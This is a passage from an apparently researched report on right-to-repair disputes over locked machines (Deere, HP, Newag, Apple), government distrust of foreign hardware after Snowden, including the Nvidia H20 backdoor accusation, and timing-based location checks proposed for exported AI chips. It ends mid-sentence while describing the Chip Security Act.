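The farmers' 2022 lawsuit against Deere and the FTC's January 2025 lawsuit both went before Judge Iain Johnston. In June 2025, Johnston refused to rule for Deere at an early stage of the FTC case, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). Also in 2025, Deere launched PRO Service, a tool that lets owners and independent shops install software on replacement units.

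In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle the farmers' case, with no finding of wrongdoing. The farmers' expert had estimated overcharges of $190 million to $387.3 million, according to DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026), so the fund equals roughly a quarter to a half of the estimated loss. More than 200,000 people are expected to be eligible, so the average share would be under $500 even before lawyers' fees are deducted from the fund.

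Deere's settlement with the FTC, announced on 8 July 2026, covers access to repair tools rather than compensation. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent shops tools equivalent to those its dealers have. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lists the required functions, which include replacing and programming control units, clearing fault codes, restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown, and resetting any electronic lock or immobiliser that prevents a repair. By 31 December 2026, owners must also be able to program units and diagnose faults offline, which matters in a field with no signal.

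Deere must set fair prices that take account of what farmers can afford. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's chairman said this should stop Deere from pricing tools out of farmers' reach, a practice close to what a Deere employee described in 2017. New tools must reach owners once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have them. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

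The order leaves pairing in place but lets more people complete it. Owners will still install files that Deere wrote, and the order does not give them the source code. One outside company makes engines for a few Deere models, and some functions on those engines depend on that company's approval.

An order of this kind has the force of law once the judge signs it. The FTC lists the case as pending, and Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The farmers' settlement has only preliminary approval, with a hearing due on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, has asked for a delay of at least 90 days. He says records from 13 farms were missing invoices and included duplicates and repairs to machines that the farmer had already sold. Martin (2026),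 in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, reported that the court had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December on Wilson's request.

*John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired article that says PRO Service has about a thousand daily users so far. There are 1.8 million Deere farm machines in the United States, but few owners repair a control unit every day. If each user needed the tool one day a year, a thousand a day would amount to 365,000 users. The article also says Deere has struggled to make its customers aware that the service exists, which is more worrying for farmers.

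### HP's printers and other makers' ink

In September 2016, cartridges stopped working in many HP OfficeJet printers. An earlier firmware update had set a date after which the printers would reject cartridges with another maker's chip. HP apologised for communicating badly and released an optional update that removed the check from the affected models, but it kept the function, which it calls Dynamic Security, in other printers.

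HP says the check protects print quality, its intellectual property and its customers' security. In 2024 its chief executive, Enrique Lores, said a malicious cartridge could pass a virus to the printer and then to the network. Researchers working with HP had shown such an attack was possible in principle. The risk is a good reason for printers to check data from any cartridge for threats, but it only weakly supports blocking every rival's chip. Lores also gave a commercial reason, describing a customer who doesn't use HP's supplies as a bad investment.

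Courts and regulators mostly objected to how HP had introduced the check. The company paid $1.5 million to settle a US class action over the 2016 incident. Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020, partly for not clearly telling buyers about the restriction. Another US settlement, approved in 2025, gave customers no money but let owners of certain models decline updates that contain Dynamic Security. HP can therefore keep selling printers that reject other makers' chips, as long as it tells buyers.

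### Polish trains that would not start

The Polish company Newag makes Impuls passenger trains. In 2022, several Impuls trains belonging to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. Neither SPS nor the operator could find a mechanical fault. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers and got the trains running again.

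The researchers reported in December 2023 that the software contained several hidden conditions for locking a train. One version locked the train after it had stood still for a long time, as it would during a major overhaul. Another contained the map coordinates of workshops that competed with Newag and locked a train that stayed at one of them. The researchers also found a check on a component's serial number and a secret sequence of buttons in the cab that released a lock. The software could apply these conditions without any command from Newag.

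Newag denied putting the locks in its software, suggested that someone else had tampered with it, and warned that the researchers' changes might make the trains unsafe. It sued the researchers and SPS. The safety concern should be taken seriously, because trains should not run on unapproved software. But tampering is a poor explanation for the locks, since the researchers found them on trains from several operators and the locks favoured Newag's own workshops. Polish prosecutors opened an investigation, and no court is known to have decided who wrote the code.

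If the researchers are right, this was the most serious of the four cases, because the railway had no way to know why its trains had failed and could easily have blamed SPS. Deere's customers, by contrast, knew that some repairs required a dealer, and HP eventually described its check.

### Apple's gradual retreat on pairing

In 2016 some iPhones stopped working entirely, showing only the message "Error 53", after an independent repairer had replaced the home button, which contained a fingerprint reader. Apple said the check that disabled the phones protected fingerprint data from a malicious sensor, but it soon released an update that restored them without enabling fingerprint recognition on the new button. The update showed that Apple could protect the data without disabling the whole phone. In 2018 an Australian court fined Apple A$9 million for telling customers that they had lost their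 right to a remedy because a third party had repaired their device.

Apple continued to pair screens, batteries and cameras with individual devices, which often showed a warning or lost a feature when the serial numbers did not match. It argued that people should know whether a part is genuine, and that fingerprint and face sensors need special protection. The security argument is much stronger for face scanners than for batteries.

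In April 2024, soon after Oregon passed a law against parts pairing, Apple announced that it would support used genuine parts in recent iPhones. Since that autumn, owners and repairers have been able to pair many of these parts on the phone itself, without asking Apple to approve each repair. Parts from other makers can still trigger a notice. Apple also extended Activation Lock to components, so a part from a phone marked as lost or stolen cannot be paired in another phone.

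### What the laws permit and forbid

| Law | What it permits or requires | What it forbids | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's 2024 act | Makers must supply parts, tools and manuals for consumer electronics | Using pairing to block or weaken a working replacement part, or to show misleading warnings | The pairing rules cover only products made after 1 January 2025 |
| Colorado's 2023 act | Makers of farm machinery must supply software, parts and tools | Withholding them from owners and independent shops | Consumer electronics, which a later act covers |
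| Exemptions to the US ban on breaking digital locks | Owners may bypass software locks to repair phones, vehicles, tractors and many other devices | The ban still prevents people from selling the tools to do it | They expire every three years unless renewed |
| EU repair directive | Makers must repair listed products, including phones and washing machines, at a reasonable price | Blocking repairs with contracts, hardware or software without a legitimate reason | Printers, tractors and trains |

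Apple opposed Oregon's ban on parts pairing on security grounds, and one of its engineers testified against it. The act is stricter than earlier laws in New York, California and Minnesota, which require manufacturers to supply parts and instructions but don't ensure that a paired part will work once installed. Colorado and Washington have since passed similar limits on pairing in consumer electronics. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026), counted more than 33 new repair bills in the first weeks of 2026. Many of the newer bills would strengthen the limits on pairing or require repair tools to work offline. Laws in Connecticut and Texas were also due to take effect in 2026.

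A 1998 US copyright law forbids people to bypass the locks that protect software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one has covered tractors since 2015. It lets farmers break a tractor's lock to repair it, but companies still may not sell programs designed for the job, and few farmers can write their own. The German broadcaster DW reported that some farmers had turned to pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software.

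EU countries had to apply the repair directive from 31 July 2026. It protects consumers, but not businesses such as railways or commercial farms. Manufacturers of the listed products may not refuse to repair a product just because someone else has worked on it, and may not prevent independent repairers from using compatible or second-hand parts that comply with the law. However, they can justify software restrictions by "legitimate and objective factors", including intellectual property. Companies already defend their locks on such grounds, so the directive's effect will depend on how strictly courts interpret the exception.

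### Which locks are left

HP removed its cartridge check from the printers in the 2016 dispute, and Apple stopped disabling phones whose home button had been replaced. Dragon Sector got the Polish trains running again without Newag's help. In each case, the manufacturer had difficulty defending the lock because it had disabled a product that worked before.

Deere's restrictions and Apple's pairing of used parts now prevent fewer people from completing a repair. HP still uses its check on the printers it sells, and the FTC's order does not require Deere to remove its ability to disable machines remotely.

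Customers alone had little effect on Deere. The FTC alleged that Deere's share of large tractor sales exceeded the combined share of its two biggest US rivals, and that replacing a machine often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Like buyers who disliked Intel's Management Engine, farmers could not easily switch brands. After years of complaints, Deere offered a limited tool and a written promise, but it released a tool that could program control units only after the FTC had sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced Deere, though the company was also facing the farmers' case and a growing number of state bills.

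### The same lock, used on thieves

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved them about 1,100 km to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the combines because somebody had locked them remotely. The machines' GPS units showed where they had gone. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, the CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, relied on a local businessman. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad gave this account some support, also saying that the stolen machines had been locked.

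Deere's critics also enjoyed the story. Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) carried the subheading "Finally, an ethical use of the Deere security system." A lock that stops a thief in Chechnya could also stop a farmer in Iowa. The dealer owned the stolen machines and wanted them stopped, so the command served the owner. A farmer waiting for a technician wants the combine running, while the company gains from the delay because it may sell a part.

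Unlike an anti-theft lock, which normally does nothing until a theft and then harms the thief, a repair lock harms an honest owner who has paid for the machine. This often happens at harvest time, when a day's delay can ruin part of a crop.

Approving of the lock in Melitopol therefore did not mean approving of the manufacturer's power in general. DW noted the worry that someone could disable such vehicles for any reason, and people later raised the same worry about Chinese-made buses and solar inverters. Thieves could also still sell the locked machines for spare parts, and some experts thought hackers could get them running again.

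Unlocking a machine for repairs could help a thief, since anyone who can reset an immobiliser can start a stolen tractor. The FTC's order deals with this by having the tool check users' credentials and whether they are authorised to work on that machine. Deere may also require an independent shop to get the owner's consent, as long as Deere does not make consent unreasonably hard to give.

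## Governments' distrust of foreign hardware after Snowden

When a government buys foreign equipment, a company in another country may control the firmware. In 2013 and 2014 journalists published secret documents, most of them from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, showing that the agency intercepted parcels of network equipment and hid spying tools inside. China and Russia then stepped up their efforts to replace American products, while the United States and its allies excluded Chinese ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 AI chip. The regulator is not known to have published any evidence of a backdoor, but Chinese companies bought very few H20s afterwards.

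### How the NSA tampered with equipment

In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel described the NSA's interception of parcels. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA report from June 2010, with a photograph of staff opening a Cisco box.

1. A foreign target orders a router, server or computer.
2. The NSA diverts the parcel to a secret workshop.
3. Technicians open the box and add an implant, which may be altered firmware or an extra component.
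4. They repack the equipment and send it on to the customer.
5. Once the equipment is running, the implant contacts a server that the NSA controls.

In the report's example, the equipment was on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, and the implant first made contact several months later. The NSA had expected access to the company's internet backbone, and then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used it too.

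Der Spiegel also published details of a 50-page catalogue, dating from about 2008, that listed tools NSA staff could use to break into particular products. Some tools were free, and the most expensive cost $250,000.

| Tool | Product | Where it hid |
|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Boot firmware |
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Firmware |
| HALLUXWATER | Huawei Eudemon firewalls | Boot firmware |
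| IRATEMONK | Hard disks from Seagate, Western Digital and others | The disk's own firmware |

These tools would remain after the operating system was reinstalled. The Dell tool ran in System Management Mode, a privileged state of the main processor that the Sinkclose flaw exposed in AMD machines a decade later.

Der Spiegel did not name its source for the catalogue. Bruce Schneier, who had worked with Snowden's documents, doubted that it came from Snowden.

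### What the manufacturers knew

Der Spiegel found nothing in the documents to suggest that the companies in the catalogue had helped the NSA or knew about the tools. Huawei's inclusion supports this, since a Chinese company was unlikely to work with American intelligence. Other documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold to other countries. Intercepting equipment during shipping does not require the manufacturer's help either.

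But some companies did cooperate. The NSA's 2013 budget included about $255 million for a project that worked with technology companies to influence the design of commercial products, sometimes covertly. The published pages did not name the companies. The New York Times also reported that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into hardware that a foreign target had ordered. That account came from an unnamed person, not a document, so it is weaker evidence.

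The Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, is a confirmed case of a manufacturer that worked for intelligence agencies. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed, from internal histories, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The machines used ciphers that the NSA could break, which most of the staff did not know. In the 1980s about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. German intelligence left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

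The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto AG and never bought its machines. This protected their secrets, while countries that trusted the neutral Swiss supplier had theirs exposed for decades.

The evidence is much weaker for Bloomberg Businessweek's October 2018 report that Chinese military agents had added chips as small as a grain of rice to circuit boards made for the American server company Supermicro. The servers supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US and British cybersecurity authorities said they had no reason to doubt the denials.

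Supermicro's share price fell by about 41% that day. The company hired investigators, who tested samples of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Their findings call for some caution because Supermicro paid for the investigation. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. Still, nobody has publicly produced an extra chip in eight years, even though one could be photographed and taken apart.

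### What the revelations cost American companies

In November 2013 Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, reported that orders from emerging markets had fallen by 12% from a year earlier, with drops of 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Robert Lloyd, its head of sales and development, said Snowden's revelations were making customers rethink their decisions.

Der Spiegel's report on the interception of parcels cannot explain these figures, because it appeared a month later. Customers might have been reacting to earlier reports that the NSA collected data from American internet companies, but growth in emerging economies was also slowing. Cisco's annual revenue fell by 3% to $47.1 billion in the 2014 financial year, then rose to $49.2 billion, more than before the disclosures.

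Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014, two days after the publication of Greenwald's book, which included the photograph. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote, and asked for new rules of conduct for the intelligence agencies. In 2015 a Cisco executive said the company was sending some sensitive customers' orders to unrelated addresses so that spies could not tell which parcels to intercept.

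China's central government bought less from Cisco. Reuters counted 60 Cisco products on the government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Most of the products added in those years were Chinese, and the list also dropped Apple. These changes are consistent with distrust after Snowden's disclosures, but they would look the same if officials had used the disclosures as a pretext to favour local companies.

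Forecast losses in cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, were much larger. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. It assumed the providers would lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market to competitors. The research firm Forrester thought the total could reach $180 billion by 2016, partly because it expected American customers to leave too.

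American cloud companies grew very quickly. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown even faster without Snowden, so this does not refute the forecasts. But European providers should have gained from the distrust, and Synergy Research found that their share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as Forrester forecast.

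In the best-known study with a comparison group, Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker followed 282 Google search terms in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell relative to the others. People clearly noticed the disclosures and changed their behaviour, but hardware buyers may not have responded the same way, because replacing a network of routers is far more expensive than changing a search.

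### Governments replace foreign products

China distrusted foreign hardware before Snowden, as its 1999 notice about the Pentium III serial number shows. In September 2014 its banking regulator told banks that "secure and controllable" technology should make up 75% of their total by 2019. The New York Times reported that detailed rules would require suppliers to hand over source code and build in ports through which Chinese officials could monitor data. Foreign companies and governments objected, and China suspended the rules in April 2015.

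China revived the policy in other forms. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that China had ordered government offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of 18 approved processors, all Chinese, and new guidelines steered government buyers away from Intel and AMD.

Russia announced in 2014 that it would develop its own processors, called Baikal, to replace Intel's and AMD's in government computers. State bodies were buying about 700,000 PCs and 300,000 servers a year, which looked like enough demand to support a domestic industry. But designing the chips at home still left Russia dependent on a foreign manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which stopped supplying them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

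American distrust of Huawei also came before the Snowden disclosures. A congressional committee recommended in 2012 that US companies avoid its equipment. Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018, and the same year Congress barred US agencies from buying its products. In 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

Britain had unusually good evidence about Huawei's equipment because the company funded a centre where British staff inspected its code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects. The inspectors also could not confirm that the source code they had read matched the software in British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The inspections justified concern about quality but did not find a backdoor. Britain later banned Huawei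 equipment mainly because US sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chip suppliers.

Allies can distrust one another's hardware too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of US control through embedded software.

### Inverters, buses and routers

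China makes most of the inverters that convert solar panels' current for the electricity grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese inverters. Such a radio could bypass the firewall that an electricity company uses to block remote commands. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the makers or say how many inverters had radios. Nobody has published a test that others could check.

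Remote disabling of inverters is better established than the hidden radios. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 somebody disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere from China. The incident led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. That same month, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese remote access to its larger solar, wind and battery sites.

In 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL, inside a mountain where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over a mobile connection. This connection gave it access to the battery and power controls, so in theory it could stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and the bus's cameras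 had no internet connection. Removing the SIM card would cut the link. Many modern vehicles, including those from Western makers, allow similar remote access.

Researchers have found more suspicious functions in some smaller products. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), two researchers describe a service installed on Unitree's Go1 robot dogs that let anyone spy on their owners. A backdoor open to everyone could be a careless mistake, since an intelligence agency would normally want to keep others out. More than 20 router models from ZBT Link regularly contacted a server in China and could receive instructions from it, according to DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone used this function against customers.

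### The summons over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, giving it less computing power than its best chips to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it there, which halted sales. In July the government said it would grant licences. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that makers of foreign chips might have built backdoors into them. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

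*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the Chinese regulator's statement, which gave two grounds for the summons. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The statement did not name the experts or cite a test. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

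The summons itself carried no penalty, and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible amount for Nvidia. A formal security review would have been much more serious. Geopolitechs notes that after the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, operators of important infrastructure had to stop buying from it and many private companies became wary. In 2024 an industry group called for a similar review of Intel.

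Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", according to Macao News.

On 10 August 2025, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian made the most detailed case against Nvidia's H20 chip. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways Nvidia could build a remote shutdown. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) links the account to China's state broadcaster.

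- A hidden circuit in the power management module could cut the chip's power after a set time, such as 500 hours of use.
- The start-up firmware could check the chip's location or licence and refuse to run.
- An update to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, could carry an instruction that activates a hidden function.

All three are technically plausible, but the article describes what a maker could do and does not report that anyone had found such a function in an H20. It also cites an American think tank's report that leading chips, including Nvidia's, already had many of the functions needed to enforce rules on their use. Such functions can include secure boot and attestation, which help in building controls but do not by themselves locate or disable a chip.

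CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that no public evidence supported the accusation. None is known to have appeared since. China has plenty of H20s and skilled engineers to examine them, and a confirmed backdoor would have been a propaganda success. The lack of evidence therefore counts against the accusation, though it cannot rule out a function that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

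The regulator had better reason to worry about future chips. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had proposed "leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. A Chinese official could reasonably read "existing" as an admission that the chips already had such features. CSIS calls the H20 dispute an early example of a backlash against embedded security features, but the backlash was against features that American politicians had proposed, and nobody has shown that the H20 contained them.

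### What Chinese companies bought

| Nvidia's financial quarter | Sales |
|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the licence rule took effect |
| May to July 2025 | No H20s to customers in China |
| August to October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H20's Hopper family to China |

Nvidia (2025) reported the first figure along with a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it could not use because of the US licence rule. Fortune (2025) reported no H20 sales to China in the following quarter, but the summons did not cause this, because the quarter had ended four days earlier.

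The small sales from August to October 2025 are better evidence of Chinese resistance, because the US was granting licences by then. Nvidia had thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, later said that large orders never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Tencent announced in August that it had enough AI chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

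The summons was only one source of pressure. Two members of the US cabinet had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip. Geopolitechs thought this had greatly increased Chinese scepticism. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which had not been part of the backdoor accusation.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and Washington later approved 10 Chinese buyers. Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 it told companies they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That month a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived,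 according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips under Chinese import licences in August, but most of their US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the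 halt was permanent. It may not last, since Nvidia's August outlook also assumed no revenue from AI computing chips in China, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth there.

### Security fears or industrial policy

Beijing had real security reasons to avoid American chips. The NSA had tampered with exported equipment before, and American politicians were openly discussing how to track AI chips. Washington could also cut off supply without a hidden switch in the hardware, as it did in April 2025 when it stopped H20 sales with an ordinary licence rule. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of these chips. Buying from Huawei reduces dependence on American suppliers and helps a Chinese manufacturer, so security concerns and industrial policy often lead to the same decision.

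China's conduct fits industrial policy better than fear of a backdoor where the two would lead to different decisions. Yuyuan Tantian also complained that the H20 was slow and used too much electricity, neither of which is related to spying. A company's reasons for buying an H200 help officials decide when a Chinese chip would do instead, but they do not make the H200 any safer. Limiting imports does have some security value, because it restricts how much computing a foreign government could shut down. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) gave the simpler explanation that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

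China's response to new American legislation also concentrated on trade. In July 2026, senators moved to add several chip bills, including the one on location checks, to the annual defence bill. In a statement quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), the Chinese embassy complained about damage to supply chains and the blocking of Chinese companies. The quoted parts did not mention backdoors or tracking. This is weak evidence, because the embassy was responding to several bills at once.

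How officials treated the chips already in China is the best guide to how seriously they took the accusation. In a late-November report by the state-run Global Times, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), the technology analyst Chen Jing said that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' operations for another six to 12 months. If the regulator had thought Washington could switch off the H20, its most urgent step would have been to remove the ones already running Chinese services, but no public order to do so is known.

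## Location checks on AI chips

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American proposals to track exported chips. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make companies show that AI chips sold abroad have not reached China or another country under a US arms embargo. They could do this by timing a chip's replies to a server at a known location, which requires no hardware changes. Nvidia argued in August 2025 against putting remote controls in chips. In November 2026, with Congress close to passing the bill, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its location software.

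### The smuggling problem

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but nobody knows how many are smuggled in. One estimate for 2024 and 2025 is more than 450,000, according to Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest, and the result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, 50,000 chips in known schemes would imply a total of 100,000 if those were half of all smuggled chips, and 500,000 if they were a tenth.

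Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, relies on trade records, tips, intelligence and visits to buyers. Its resources are extremely limited, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices stop being useful once someone finds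 them or separates them from the chips.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

A timing check works in four steps.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

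Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, a third slower than in empty space, so the limit for a round trip is:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Singapore. If the chip replies over fibre to a Singapore server in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 km of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or more than 17 over a faster radio link.

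| Fastest reply to the Singapore server | Greatest distance by fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| 4 ms | 400 km | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Only over a perfectly direct cable |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Singapore on a slow connection |
| No reply | No limit | Yes, but it could also be switched off |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign. The server can therefore send several requests and use the fastest reply. If four replies take 9, 6, 4 and 7 milliseconds, the 4-millisecond reply means the chip must be within 400 km of the server.

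This method is much less precise than GPS. A 4-millisecond reply cannot show whether a chip is in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but that hardly matters if the only aim is to rule out China. The margin is smaller near the Chinese border. The Chinese city of Nanning is roughly 330 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than 3.3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. Timing is still precise enough to help enforce export controls, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS.

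### What a smuggler could fake

Without the signature, a smuggler could move the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap PC in Singapore to reply in its place. The signature prevents this because the PC does not have the chip's key. It would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, which again takes at least 26 milliseconds. The chip cannot sign in advance because the number is new each time.

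Someone trying to cheat a timing check can only add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. That doesn't help a smuggler, who wants a chip that is far away to look as if it were in Singapore. This is one reason IAPS considers timing harder to fake than GPS, where a transmitter that imitates the satellites can fool the receiver.

Timing has weaknesses too. If someone extracted the key from a chip, a computer in Singapore could use the copy to answer in its place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missing reply would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything, because chips break down and some data centres stay offline for security, so someone would have to check in person.

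The server also needs a record of which chips to check and where they should be, so IAPS recommended combining timing with a central register of chips. This would make the hardware identifier in each chip much more important, because officials could use it to look up the chip's owner and approved location.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, CSET's 2026 assessment by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation methods include GPS, timing, and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

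CSET judged location checks by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than timing in any scenario, probably because an inspector has to travel to every site, while software can repeat its check at little extra cost.

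The simulation shows that the ranking holds across a wide range of assumptions, but it cannot show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing had "serious limitations" and that nobody could know how much smuggling it would deter. He expected it mainly to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Inspectors would still be useful because they can follow up those leads and look for chips that are switched off or missing.

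### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced their version of the bill on 15 May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House effort, according to *Action Alert* (2026), in which the lobbying group FDD Action urged members to support the bill.

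The original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" only in general terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more detailed version on 26 March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Under the June text, companies could use several kinds of check:

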